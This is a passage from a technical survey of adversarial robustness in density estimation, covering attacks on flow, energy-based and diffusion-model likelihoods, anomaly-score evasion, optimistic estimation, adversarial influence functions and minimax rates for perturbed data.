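An energy-based model is freer still. Its network gives every point a number $E(x)$, the energy, and the density is $e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the total probability 1. For images, $Z$ is an integral over all possible images and is out of reach. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the ideal energy as minus the log density up to a constant. (Its "adversarial training" pits the model against a second network that generates samples, as in generative adversarial networks, and involves no perturbation budget.)

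An attacker does not need the missing constant $Z$, because it cancels in the rise in NLL from a perturbation, $E(x+\delta)-E(x)$. PGD therefore works as it does for a flow. Training is harder because changing the parameters changes $Z$. Maximum likelihood training lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of samples from the model, and drawing those samples is slow and often unstable.

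*Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* avoids the sampling used to train most energy-based models. Yin, Li and Rohde perturb unrelated images until a classifier accepts them as real data, then train the classifier to reject them. Repeating this removes the false peaks that the perturbed images reach. But they prove that with unlimited perturbations, the ideal classifier outputs ½ wherever data can occur and at most ½ elsewhere, so it learns where data can occur but not how often. For Gaussian data, it would give the same output at the centre as two standard deviations away, although the density is 7.4 times as high at the centre. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that most energy-based models have a similar fault in practice, because their training stops the sampling too early.

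*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) models clean images, perturbed images and labels jointly, and trains the network to shrink the energy difference between clean and perturbed images. That difference is the density's sensitivity to the perturbation. A flat density would minimize it, so the method needs its other training terms to keep the density informative.

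## Testing whether a density model is robust

Nobody can compute the worst-case NLL of a large neural network exactly. An attack gives a lower bound on it, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Suppose an application can tolerate an NLL of at most 5. An attack that reaches 6 shows that the model fails, and a certified bound of 4 shows that it passes. An attack that reaches only 4 is inconclusive, because a stronger attack might exceed 5.

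The earlier mixture of two Gaussians, centred at 0 and 4, illustrates both bounds. The data point at 1 has an NLL of 2.09, and an adversary can move it anywhere between −2 and 4. PGD moves it to 2, where the NLL is 2.92, so the worst-case NLL is at least 2.92. Every position in the range is within 2 units of one of the centres, so the density is at least half that of a standard Gaussian at distance 2, and the NLL is at most 3.61. The actual worst case is at −2, where the NLL is 3.61.

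### A test procedure

The analyst should choose the norm and the budget before training, because the ranking of two models can depend on both, and a researcher who picks the budget afterwards can choose which model wins. At a budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, the hybrid Glow model beats the one trained only on attacked images, but it loses at a budget of 8. Condessa and Kolter similarly found that their VAEs scored better against weak attacks when trained with small budgets, and better against strong attacks when trained with large ones. The norm matters because it determines which changes an attacker can make. Capping the change to each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image at 8 allows a total Euclidean length of 443, but an attacker with a Euclidean budget of that size could instead turn three pixel values from black to white.

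The results should include both the clean and the worst-case NLL. Judging models only by sensitivity favours flat densities, and the worst-case NLL alone doesn't show how much the protection worsens the NLL on clean data. For pixels and bits, a uniform model's NLL is a useful reference because no attack can change it.

Each model also needs to be tested with an attack computed against that model, which the PeTeR comparison did not do. Let model A be a Gaussian with variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and let model B have the same centre with the variances swapped. Moving a point at the centre up by 1 is the worst attack of that length on A, and it adds 0.5 nats to the negative log-likelihood. The same move adds 0.125 nats under B, so B looks four times as robust. But moving the point sideways by 1 adds 0.5 nats under B, so B is as sensitive as A.

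Random noise of the same size as the attack serves as a control. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, moving a typical point by 1 in a random direction adds 0.5 nats to the negative log-likelihood on average, while moving it straight away from the mean adds about 56. A model with such a gap is robust to measurement noise but not to an attack. If the noise does more damage than the attack, the attack has missed the worst case. The comparison is fair only if the sizes match. Noise drawn uniformly between −8 and 8 for each pixel value has a typical length of only 256, whereas choosing −8 or 8 at random gives 443, the maximum within those limits.

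Finally, the analyst should report a certified bound if the model has one. The gap between this bound and the attack result is the most that a stronger attack could add. This gap was small for the MNIST VAE trained at a budget of 0.1. The bound holds only for the norm and budget for which it was computed.

### When attacks stop too early

The number of attack steps can change the result completely. Pope and colleagues used increasing numbers of steps to attack a RealNVP flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs.

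| Attack steps | Bits per dimension | Increase over clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | – |
| 10 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 24.9 | 22.0 |

The 10-step attack does only about half as much damage as the 50-step attack. The score is still rising at 50 steps, so 24.9 is only a lower bound on the worst case. RealNVP was not robust by any of these measurements, so stopping early did not change the conclusion here, but it could easily do so for a model trained to withstand attacks.

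Pope and colleagues followed good practice by testing their robust Glow models with more than the 10 attack steps used in training. However, they did not vary the number of test steps for these models, so more steps might have raised the scores further. For a uniform model to do better than the hybrid CIFAR-10 model, a stronger attack would have to raise the hybrid model's score from 5.9 to more than 8 bits per dimension. That would nearly double the increase the attack has caused so far. It is unclear whether anyone has since tried a stronger attack.

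A simple rule is to keep doubling the number of steps until the score stops changing. This is necessary but not sufficient, because an attack can converge to a point that isn't the worst one. In the mixture example, PGD stays at 2 however many steps it takes. Starting from random positions within the budget helps, because a third of the allowed range lies to the left of the peak at 0, and an attack that starts there ends at the true worst position, −2. The chance that ten random starts all miss that third is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%.

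More recent tests of outlier detectors use many more than 50 attack steps. *RODEO* (2025) uses PGD with 1,000 steps and 10 random restarts, along with attacks that adapt to the model. These tests cover outlier scores in general rather than likelihoods, but the same standard would suit density models that take little compute to evaluate.

### Making an anomaly score as normal

A detector that flags inputs with a high NLL can also miss an anomalous input that someone has altered to bring its NLL into the normal range. Pope and colleagues did this with a noise image, which they tuned to a score of 4.2, and they describe Glow and RealNVP as extremely sensitive to attacks in both directions. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) found the same two failures in detectors built on classifiers, using perturbations too small to change what an image shows.

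A model can have low sensitivity on normal data and still fail in this way. Suppose normal data follow a standard Gaussian, and a model puts 99% of its probability on that distribution and the other 1% on a narrow Gaussian at 10, with standard deviation 0.01. The model's density is at least 0.99 times the correct one everywhere, so its NLL on any point, perturbed or not, is at most 0.01 nats too high. The usual tests would therefore reveal almost no problem. But the narrow peak is as high as the centre of a standard Gaussian. An anomaly at 9.6 has an NLL of 47.0, and moving it by 0.4 to the peak lowers this to 0.92, about the same as for a normal point at 0.

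The clean and worst-case NLL miss the peak because both average over normal data, which almost never come near 10. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) concludes more broadly that likelihood, as both a training objective and a measure of success, leaves out important parts of the problem of detecting attacks.

Small perturbations may also change the scores of anomalies more than those of normal inputs. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds a detector on this observation. The detector replaces each input's score with the most anomalous score within a small distance of that input, which should change the scores of normal inputs less. The scores come from classifiers, so the pattern may not hold for densities. If it does, sensitivity measured on normal data understates how much an attacker can change an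 anomaly's score.

Defending against the reverse attack is harder. Condessa and Kolter leave it for future work, partly because it is difficult to describe the distribution of everything that is not normal. Their certificate also does not directly extend to this attack. The interval method can give an upper bound on the ELBO, but this does not bound the log-likelihood, which may be higher than the ELBO. The upper bound would be enough for a detector that used the ELBO itself as its score.

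Robust training can make the problem worse if the detector keeps a fixed threshold. With standard normal data and a per-point budget of 1, the robust Gaussian has variance 3.60. A threshold of 5 nats flags only values more than 4.98 from the mean, compared with 2.86 for the ordinary Gaussian. The two models would flag exactly the same points if each model's threshold were set to flag the same share of normal data.

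A test for the reverse failure perturbs several kinds of anomaly within the budget to lower their NLL, then counts how many fall below the threshold and pass as normal. *RODEO* tests for both failures, raising the outlier scores of normal inputs and lowering those of anomalies.

### Attacks on a diffusion model's likelihood

Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, searched for images to which a diffusion model gives too high a likelihood. They used the continuous version of a model trained on CIFAR-10, which carries an image $x_0$ to a noise vector $x_1$. The log-likelihood is

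$$\log p(x_0)=\log p_1(x_1)+\int_0^1\nabla\cdot\tilde f(x_t,t)\,dt,$$

where $p_1$ is a Gaussian and $\tilde f$ is the velocity. The integral has a plus sign because the path runs from data to noise, the opposite direction to the earlier formula.

The term $\nabla\cdot\tilde f$ is the trace of a 3,072-row matrix $J$ of derivatives. Computing it exactly takes network evaluations in proportion to the number of rows, so Arvinte and colleagues estimate the trace as $z^\top Jz$, where each entry of $z$ is randomly 1 or −1. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), $z=(1,1)$ gives 10 and $z=(1,-1)$ gives 2, and their average is the trace, 6.

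The attacks follow the gradient through a fast version of this calculation, with 21 solver steps and one fixed $z$. Arvinte and colleagues check the outcome with 1,001 solver steps and a new $z$ at every step, so that an attack cannot succeed just by exploiting errors in the fast version. Even the fast version takes about 34 seconds and 48 GB of memory per attack step, so 500 attack steps would take almost five hours.

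They tried six attacks, all meant to lower the NLL. The next table shows one example of each, with the sign of the published log-likelihoods reversed. The scores are per pixel value but not in bits per dimension, so they can't be compared with those of the flows. Complexity is the image's PNG file size in bytes per pixel value.

| Where the attack searches | NLL, fast | NLL, accurate | Complexity |
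|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph, no attack | −2.38 | −2.33 | 0.802 |
| Near the photograph | −3.77 | −3.49 | 0.783 |
| Near the photograph, with a reward for fine detail | −2.41 | −2.18 | 0.876 |
| Near random noise | −1.37 | −1.27 | 0.831 |
| Near random noise, using only the $\log p_1$ term | −0.91 | −0.92 | 0.858 |
| Near the photograph's noise vector $x_1$ | −4.67 | −6.69 | 0.400 |
| Anywhere in the pixel range | −4.88 | −3.72 | 0.603 |

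The attack near the photograph could change each pixel value by just under 8 levels out of 255, and it lowered the NLL by making the image smoother. When the attacker also had to add fine detail, the attack failed to lower the NLL for most images. No attack near random noise brought the NLL down to the average for real test images. Across 20 samples, Arvinte and colleagues found no image that was both highly probable and complex, and conclude that the likelihood is robust against attacks of this kind.

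This claim is narrower than robustness in the sense of a low worst-case NLL, because none of the attacks tried to raise the NLL of a normal image. It also depends on the attacks being strong enough. The attack that rewarded fine detail converged fastest and most reliably, which supports the main finding. The attack on the full likelihood near random noise was the least stable and sometimes diverged. Arvinte and colleagues see this as a sign of gradient masking, where the gradient is little help in finding better perturbations even though they may exist. Using only the $\log p_1$ term made the attack converge much more reliably.

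The paper's data show that at least one attack missed images with much lower NLLs than the one it found. The unlimited attack in the table reached an NLL of −3.72, but seven single-colour images, scored without any optimization, had NLLs between −4.63 and −7.55. The attack could have reached any of them. It also ranked ahead of the attack on the noise vector under the fast calculation, but behind it under the accurate calculation.

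### When the meaning of the image changes

The attack on the noise vector sometimes produced recognizable pictures, and in one case it turned a vehicle into the silhouette of a cat. Arvinte and colleagues argue that a good density model should allow this. CIFAR-10 contains cats, so a picture that has become a cat should have a high density, even if the starting image showed something else.

The argument holds for attacks that can change an image freely, but it does not justify a drop in NLL when the content stays the same. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* avoids this problem by requiring that an anomalous input still be anomalous after the perturbation. The smoothed photograph still shows the same object, so its content cannot explain why its NLL fell by 1.16 per pixel value. The drop may still be correct, since smooth photographs could be more probable than grainy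 ones.

Even a perfect model can assign high likelihood to an input with no recognizable content. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, where the NLL is about 1,536 nats lower than for a typical sample. Yet samples lie about 55 units from the centre, because there is so little volume near it. Among photographs, a blank image may likewise have high density but be atypical. A detector could flag unusually low NLLs as well as high ones, but an attacker could then stop perturbing the input as soon as its NLL looked normal.

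Arvinte and colleagues suggest correcting the likelihood for complexity and say the corrected score would be safe to use for anomaly detection. They did not attack that score directly, and their example with added detail gives some reason to doubt this. The image's PNG size rose by about 0.6 bits per pixel value, while its log-likelihood fell by only about 0.2. If the correction subtracts the full PNG size from the NLL, the corrected NLL falls by about 0.4, so the perturbed image looks more normal than the original. This is not yet a successful attack on a detector, because the original was a normal photograph, but it shows that small perturbations can move the corrected score too.

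### Later tests of the link with complexity

Later work supports the link between simplicity and high likelihood. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) blurred photographs of faces at a higher resolution and found that blurring always increased the likelihood. Likelihood had a 97% correlation with PNG file size, with smaller files more probable. Their 1,344 images covered seven levels of blur, from none to very strong, so the correlation is probably weaker among ordinary photographs. They also built a sampler that targets high densities. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurs, depending on its starting noise level, although the training data contained no cartoons. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) reports that the more probable images among typical samples also have less detail.

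The reverse failure can occur without an attacker. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) trained a model on CIFAR-10 and scored it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The model assigned these photographs a lower NLL, as measured by the negative ELBO, than its training images. A detector that flags only high NLLs would let most of them through, so the test for this failure should include unaltered anomalies as well as attacked ones.

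None of these three studies repeats the search for images that are both complex and highly probable, so the evidence that such images do not exist still comes from one model and 20 samples.

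## Recovering means and other parameters from perturbed data

Suppose the clean data follow a Gaussian with variance 1, and independent measurement noise adds 0.25. In a very large sample, the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is then 1.25. The root mean square size of the noise is 0.5, so an analyst might try robust maximum likelihood with an average budget of 0.5. The earlier formula gives a robust estimate of $(\sqrt{1.25}+0.5)^2=2.62$, which is much further from the true value of 1 than the ordinary estimate is.

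The noise spread the points out, so a correction should reduce the variance estimate. An analyst who knows that the noise is independent of the clean values can subtract the noise variance from it, which gives $1.25-0.25=1$.

Without that knowledge, the budget only implies that the clean standard deviation lies between $\sqrt{1.25}-0.5=0.62$ and $\sqrt{1.25}+0.5=1.62$. The robust fit returns the upper end, so it could be too high by 1. The ordinary estimate, 1.12, is in the middle and can't be off by more than 0.5.

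### Assuming the most favourable perturbation

Optimistic estimation reverses the adversary's goal. It assumes that someone has already perturbed the data, and looks for the nearby data that fit the model best:

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n-\log p_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),$$

with a budget on the movements $\delta_i$ as before. Brofos, Shu and Zhang (2016) presented the method under this name. They report more accurate parameters from noisy data for linear regression, logistic regression and Ising models, in which pairs of binary variables interact.

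For the Gaussian, the most favourable movement pulls every point towards the mean, and the fitted variance is $(\sqrt{1.25}-0.5)^2=0.38$. This is the lower end of the possible range, and it is correct only if the perturbation stretched the data. Independent noise also moves many points inwards, so the optimistic fit overcorrects. With a budget of 1.12 or more, every point can reach the mean, so the fitted variance is zero and the likelihood is unbounded.

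Optimism works much better in the earlier regression with errors in the recorded feature, where the true slope is 2, least squares gives 1.6 and the robust fit gives about 1.07. An optimistic fit may correct each recorded feature by some $\delta$, but pays a price for doing so instead of facing a fixed cap. If the price is the variance of the response noise divided by that of the feature errors, $1/0.25=4$, the loss for one point is

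$$\min_\delta\big\{(y-\theta(x+\delta))^2+4\delta^2\big\}=\frac{(y-\theta x)^2}{1+\theta^2/4}.$$

In a very large sample, this loss averages $1+(2-\theta)^2/(1+\theta^2/4)$, which is smallest at the true slope, $\theta=2$. Okuno (2024), in *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression*, shows that such fits are maximum likelihood estimates for a model that treats the clean features as unknown parameters. With Gaussian errors, the method is Deming regression, which dates from the nineteenth century.

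The result depends on how heavily perturbations are penalized. Total least squares, which assumes equal error variances in the feature and the response, gives a slope of 2.31 here. A fixed cap on the perturbations can be even worse. For the four points $(-1,-3)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$, an optimistic estimator that may move each feature by up to 1 can make any slope of 1.5 or more fit perfectly. Vía and Santamaría (2015) found that total least squares performed surprisingly poorly in a linear model with noisy inputs, and that the maximum likelihood estimator for their model makes a smaller correction.

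One weakness of optimism is that it picks the single best-fitting set of clean data, even though many other sets could have produced the same records. A likelihood that averages over all the possible sets gives the correct variance of 1 in the Gaussian example.

Optimism about the responses leads to Huber's loss, a classic defence against outliers. Suppose the fit may add a correction $\mu$ to each response, with a penalty of $2|\mu|$. A residual $e$ then contributes $e^2$ to the total loss if its size is at most 1, and $2|e|-1$ if it is larger, so a residual of 10 contributes 19 instead of 100. The equivalence between penalised corrections and Huber's loss was already established for linear regression, and Okuno extends it to nonlinear models.

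*Optimistic Robust Optimization With Applications To Machine Learning* (Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov, 2017) argues for optimism in general. It holds that an analyst who suspects outliers should discount the largest errors, and one who suspects noise should try to correct for it. Optimistic problems are harder to compute because they are generally not convex, while worst-case problems often are. Norton and colleagues alternate between finding the most favourable perturbation for the current fit and refitting, which is not guaranteed to find the best overall solution.

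Okuno describes the two approaches as roughly opposite strategies, since optimism about responses reduces bias and pessimism about features reduces variance. The regression example had unlimited data, so only bias mattered. In a small sample, the lower variance of a pessimistic fit can matter more than the lower bias of an optimistic one.

Brofos and Shu (2015), in *Optimistic and Parallel Ising Model Estimation*, tested optimism on flipped labels. They used logistic regression to predict one binary variable from the others, and allowed the fit to reverse up to $\Gamma$ recorded labels to raise the likelihood. In simulations with 10 to 40 of 100 labels flipped, and 20 to 100 of 500, they report consistently smaller errors than with $\ell_1$-penalized logistic regression. The test favours their method because they flipped the labels that lowered the likelihood most, which is the corruption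 their method assumes.

The derivation also has a sign error. If reversing one label would raise the log-likelihood by 2 nats, the printed objective subtracts 2 instead of adding it, so labels that fit badly count for more, not less. If the software follows the printed objective, the experiments did not test optimistic estimation.

The same idea can apply to distributions instead of data points. Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating Optimistic Likelihoods Using (Geodesically) Convex Optimization*, score an observation by its highest likelihood under any distribution near the fitted one. They use these scores to classify observations when the fitted class distributions may be inaccurate, so the method improves classification but doesn't correct the fitted parameters.

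### How fast an adversary can move an estimate

An analyst who doesn't know which way the data moved can instead look for an estimator that moves as little as possible. Lai and Bayraktar measure this with the adversarial influence function. The adversary sees the whole sample and has an average budget $\varepsilon$. For an estimator $T$, the function is

$$\mathrm{AIF}=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\ \frac1\varepsilon\ \max_\delta\,|T(x+\delta)-T(x)|.$$

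A value of 3 means that a very small budget $\varepsilon$ lets the adversary move the estimate by about $3\varepsilon$.

The sample mean changes by the average of the $\delta_i$. When $r\ge1$, this average is at most $\varepsilon$, and the adversary can reach this bound by moving every point by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction. The function is therefore 1 for every dataset.

The median of an odd number of distinct points depends only on the middle point as long as the movements are small. The adversary therefore uses the whole budget to move that point by $\delta$, where $|\delta|^r/n=\varepsilon^r$, so the median moves by $n^{1/r}\varepsilon$. For $r=2$, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt n$.

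Many estimators of a centre lie between these two. They solve $\sum_i\psi(x_i-T)=0$, where $\psi$ determines how strongly a point pulls at a given distance. The mean has $\psi(u)=u$. Huber's estimator uses the same $\psi$ up to a limit and keeps it constant beyond. Differentiating the equation shows that a small movement of $x_i$ changes $T$ by a fraction $\psi'(x_i-T)/\sum_j\psi'(x_j-T)$ of that movement. For $r=2$, the adversary moves each point in proportion to its fraction, and the result is

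$$\mathrm{AIF}=\frac{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\psi'(x_i-T)^2}}{\big|\frac1n\sum_i\psi'(x_i-T)\big|}\ \ge\ 1.$$

Equality requires $\psi'$ to be the same at every point. The sample mean satisfies this for every data set, so no estimator of this kind is less sensitive.

The next table shows the theory applied to the five points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 7. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest points, and Huber's estimator uses a limit of 3.

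| Estimator | Estimate | AIF, average budget with $r=2$ | AIF, per-point budget | Change if the 7 becomes 1,007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Huber | 0.25 | 1.12 | 1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 1.29 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 2.24 | 1 | 0 |

Under a per-point budget, where no point moves by more than $\varepsilon$, none of the four estimates can move by more than $\varepsilon$ either, so all four are equally robust to small movements. An analyst who also fears outliers can therefore use the median without becoming more vulnerable to small movements, although the median is noisier than the mean on clean Gaussian data.

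Lai and Bayraktar note that their function describes only vanishingly small perturbations. For the median, its value is $\sqrt n$, which suggests unlimited damage in large samples. With a large standard normal sample and an average budget of 0.1 with $r=2$, the adversary can move the median by 0.42, but must move every point between 0 and 0.42 up to 0.42, not just one point. The same budget moves the mean by only 0.1.

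### Trading small movements against outliers

The classical influence function measures the effect of outliers as the change in the estimate per unit of contamination when a tiny fraction of the data sits at one distant point. For the estimators defined by $\psi$, it equals $\psi(u)/\mathbb{E}[\psi']$ for a point at distance $u$ from the centre. For the mean, this is $u$, which is unbounded.

Lai and Bayraktar minimize the adversarial influence function for $r=2$ while capping the influence of any outlier at $\xi$. If the data have a symmetric density $f$ around the centre, their solution takes the form

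$$\psi'(u)=\max\Big\{0,\ \nu-\frac{\vartheta}{f(u)}\Big\},$$

where the cap determines the constants $\nu$ and $\vartheta$. For a Gaussian, each extra unit of distance adds less pull than the one before, and beyond a cutoff it adds none.

For a standard normal with the cutoff at 2, the largest outlier influence is 1.84, so 1% contamination moves the estimate by at most about 0.018. The optimal design has an adversarial influence function of 1.04, barely better than the 1.05 of the standard Huber estimator with the same cap on outlier influence. Both protect against outliers while increasing sensitivity to small movements by only 4% or 5%. The increase becomes large only near the median, which has the lowest possible cap, 1.25, and an adversarial influence function that grows without limit as the sample grows.

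When the centre is known to be zero, the optimal estimator of scale for $r=2$ is the root mean square of the data. As in the Gaussian fit, an average budget of $\varepsilon$ can change it by at most $\varepsilon$. For Gaussian data it is the maximum likelihood estimate of the standard deviation, so the estimate of 1.12 in the opening example was the right choice for an analyst who knew only the budget. Lai and Bayraktar's Gaussian example uses the variance where it should use the standard deviation, and correcting this gives the right value of 1.

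One outlier can also ruin the root mean square, and the capped version again limits the influence of points in the tails. Bayraktar and Lai extend the theory to several parameters at once. They show that when centre and scale are both unknown, the design problem separates into one problem for each, and they find the same trade-off with outliers.

### The smallest possible error for a mean

Chao and Dobriban compute the minimax risk, the lowest worst-case expected squared error that any estimator can achieve. The clean data are $n$ independent observations in $p$ dimensions with an average variance of at most $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, and the perturbations have a Wasserstein budget $\varepsilon$ with $r=2$. The sample mean achieves the minimax risk exactly for every $\varepsilon$, against all three adversaries they consider.

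| Adversary | Minimax risk | Value for $n=100$, $p=\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $p\sigma^2/n$ | 0.0100 |
| One shift for all points | $\varepsilon^2+p\sigma^2/n$ | 0.0200 |
| Independent perturbations | $\varepsilon^2+p\sigma^2/(n-1)$ | 0.0201 |
| Coordinated perturbations | $(\varepsilon+\sigma\sqrt{p/n})^2$ | 0.0400 |

The formula for independent perturbations holds when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt p/(n-1)$, about 0.01 in the example. Below that, the risk is $(\varepsilon+\sigma\sqrt p)^2/n$.

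The error of the sample mean has two parts, the sampling error and the shift that the adversary adds. Their root mean square sizes are at most $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$ and $\varepsilon$, so together they can reach at most the sum. A coordinated adversary reaches it with the earlier attack that amplifies the sampling error:

$$X_i'=X_i+\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt n}{\sigma\sqrt p}\,(\bar X-\theta).$$

With the numbers in the table, the factor is 1, so the squared error is four times as large as without the attack.

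An adversary who has to perturb each observation independently can't see $\bar X$. With a very small budget, this adversary does the most damage by stretching each observation away from $\theta$, which increases the variance. With a larger budget, the adversary puts nearly all of it into a common shift in a randomly chosen direction. This does hardly more damage than adding a constant, so most of the extra damage in the last row comes from coordinating the perturbations across observations.

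No other estimator can do better, because the data give the analyst no way to correct for these attacks. After a common shift, the data depend on the true mean and the shift only through their sum. If the shift is equally likely to go in either direction, the analyst has no reason to prefer one correction over its opposite. The coordinated attack also adds the same vector to every point, so the differences between points do not change. For Gaussian data, the sample mean then contains all the information about $\theta$, but with a larger error.

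The printed definition of the coordinated adversary needs a correction. It limits how far the distribution of each observation may move, but not how far each observation may move from its clean value. Read literally, it allows an adversary with a budget of zero to replace the sample with 100 copies of its first observation. Each copy has the right distribution, but their mean has a variance of 1 instead of 0.01. The formulas in the table apply when the budget limits how far each observation moves from its clean value.

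### Why the mean wins when one outlier can ruin it

The Wasserstein budget depends on how far points move, so creating outliers is an inefficient way to use it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $r=2$, an adversary can move 1% of the points by 1, which shifts the mean by 0.01. Moving every point by 0.1 uses the same budget and shifts the mean ten times as far. The median is less robust than the mean here because the adversary can concentrate on points near the centre. In the large-sample example, the median shifts by 0.42, giving a squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.01 for the mean.

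Huber contamination limits only how many points are altered, not how far they move. One observation in 100 may then be wrong by 1,000, which moves the mean by 10 but barely moves the median. A Wasserstein bound would have to be 100 to allow this error. The sample mean would still be minimax under that bound, but only because the adversary could also shift every observation by 100, which no estimator can detect.

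The shape of the clean distribution can also matter. The theorem covers an unknown shape or a Gaussian one, but an analyst who knows that the data are uniform on an interval of width 1 can do better by using the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations. With 100 clean observations, the midpoint's average squared error is 0.00005, compared with 0.00083 for the mean. The midpoint is also optimal against a common shift, but it is fragile against coordinated perturbations because the adversary needs to move only the extreme points. Chao and Dobriban's upper bounds on the risk are lower for the midpoint at budgets up to about 0.0024 and lower for the mean above that. Their upper and lower bounds do not meet for budgets between roughly $n^{-3/2}$ and $n^{-1/2}$, so the best estimator in that range is still unknown. They conjecture that the midpoint between two less extreme observations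 would do better.

### Linear regression with perturbed responses

The result for the mean carries over to linear regression when the features are exact and the adversary perturbs only the responses. Let $X$ be the $n\times p$ matrix of features, let the response noise have variance $\sigma^2$, and let the responses move by a root mean square of at most $\varepsilon$. Chao and Dobriban prove that the minimax risk for the average squared error of the fitted values is

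$$\Big(\varepsilon+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac pn}\Big)^2,$$

and that least squares achieves it for every $\varepsilon$. With four coefficients, 100 observations, $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the risk rises from 0.04 to 0.09. The worst perturbation again follows the sampling error. It moves the responses in the direction in which the fitted values already miss the true ones.

Robust optimization leads to the same line. An adversary with this budget raises the root mean square residual by exactly $\varepsilon$, whatever the coefficients, so the same coefficients minimize both the ordinary and the worst-case residuals. Okuno likewise finds no evidence that assuming worst-case responses improves on least squares. Robust maximum likelihood therefore keeps the least-squares coefficients and only increases the noise variance, just as the Gaussian fit with an average budget kept the sample mean and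 widened the curve.

For estimating the coefficients themselves, least squares has a squared error within a factor of four of the minimax. The adversary can shift the estimated coefficients by a Euclidean distance of up to $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}(X)$, where $\sigma_{\min}(X)$ is the smallest singular value of $X$. This singular value is small when some features nearly duplicate others. For two standardized features with a correlation of 0.99, a budget of 0.1 can shift the coefficients by a distance of 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the same budget shifts them by at most 0.1.

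## How fast a density can be learned from perturbed data

A few numbers describe a mean or a regression line, but an analyst who wants the whole density, without assuming a bell curve or any other family, has to estimate a curve. This gives an adversary more influence, because the estimate at each location depends mainly on the few data points nearby, and the adversary can use the whole perturbation budget on them.

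### Kernel density estimation

The standard method counts the data points near the place of interest. With $n$ data points in $p$ dimensions, the kernel density estimate at $x_0$ is

$$\hat f(x_0)=\frac{1}{n h^p}\sum_{i=1}^n K\!\left(\frac{X_i-x_0}{h}\right).$$

The kernel $K$ is a bump with total area 1, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. A simple kernel in one dimension has height ½ within distance 1 of 0 and is 0 elsewhere. With the points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 7 and $h=1.5$, three of the five points lie within 1.5 of 0, so the estimate there is $3/(5\cdot3)=0.2$. No point lies within 1.5 of 4, so the estimate there is 0.

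If the density could oscillate arbitrarily fast, no method could estimate its value at a given point. The theory therefore assumes Hölder smoothness of some order $s$. For $s\le1$ this means

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,\|x-y\|^s$$

for some constant $L$, so $s=1$ limits the slope. Larger values of $s$ put the limit on derivatives. With $s=2$, for example, the slope itself can change only at a limited rate.

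The loss here is the squared error at one point, $(\hat f(x_0)-f(x_0))^2$, averaged over samples. It measures how well the analyst recovers the clean density, but it can be small even when the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is large. If the true density at 4 is 0.01, an estimate of 0 has a squared error of 0.0001, but a new observation at 4 has an infinite NLL.

### The rate under small movements

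Chao and Dobriban studied this problem for their adversary with a Wasserstein budget $\varepsilon$ who must keep the observations independent. Their upper and lower bounds in 2023 did not meet. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, reports the exact rate, found with the help of the language model GPT-5 Pro. For budgets up to 1 and a Wasserstein distance of order $r$, the minimax risk is, up to constant factors,

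$$\max\Big\{n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+p}},\ \varepsilon^{\frac{2s}{s+1+p/r}}\Big\}.$$

The first term is the classical rate for clean data. The second does not contain $n$, so more data cannot reduce the error below it.

A kernel estimate reaches this rate, and balancing three errors shows why. The kernel averages the density over a region of width $h$, where its values differ by about $h^s$, so the smoothing bias is also about $h^s$. When $s$ is large, the kernel needs a special shape to keep the bias this small. About $nh^p$ data points fall inside the region, so the sampling variance is about $1/(nh^p)$.

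The third error comes from the perturbation. The region contains a fraction of about $h^p$ of the data. If the adversary spends the whole budget there, each of these points can move by a distance $\delta$ that satisfies $h^p\delta^r=\varepsilon^r$, so $\delta=\varepsilon/h^{p/r}$. Moving a point by $\delta$ changes its kernel weight by about $\delta/h$ of the kernel's height. The estimate therefore changes by about

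$$\frac{\delta}{h}=\frac{\varepsilon}{h^{1+p/r}}.$$

The adversary could instead bring in points from far outside the region. Each must move at least $h$, so the budget allows this for at most a fraction $(\varepsilon/h)^r$ of the data. Together these points add at most about $(\varepsilon/h)^r/h^p$ to the estimate. This equals $(\varepsilon/h^{1+p/r})^r$, which is no larger than $\varepsilon/h^{1+p/r}$ whenever $\varepsilon/h^{1+p/r}$ is below 1.

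Setting the squared bias $h^{2s}$ equal to the variance gives the ordinary bandwidth, $n^{-1/(2s+p)}$. Setting the bias equal to the perturbation error gives the bandwidth $\varepsilon^{1/(s+1+p/r)}$. The squared error has the stated rate when $h$ is the larger of the two.

The next table applies the formulas with $\varepsilon=0.01$. It ignores constants, so only the comparisons between rows are meaningful.

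| Dimension $p$ | Smoothness $s$ | Order $r$ | Floor of the squared error | Data points needed to reach it | Bandwidth at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.046 | 100 | 0.22 |
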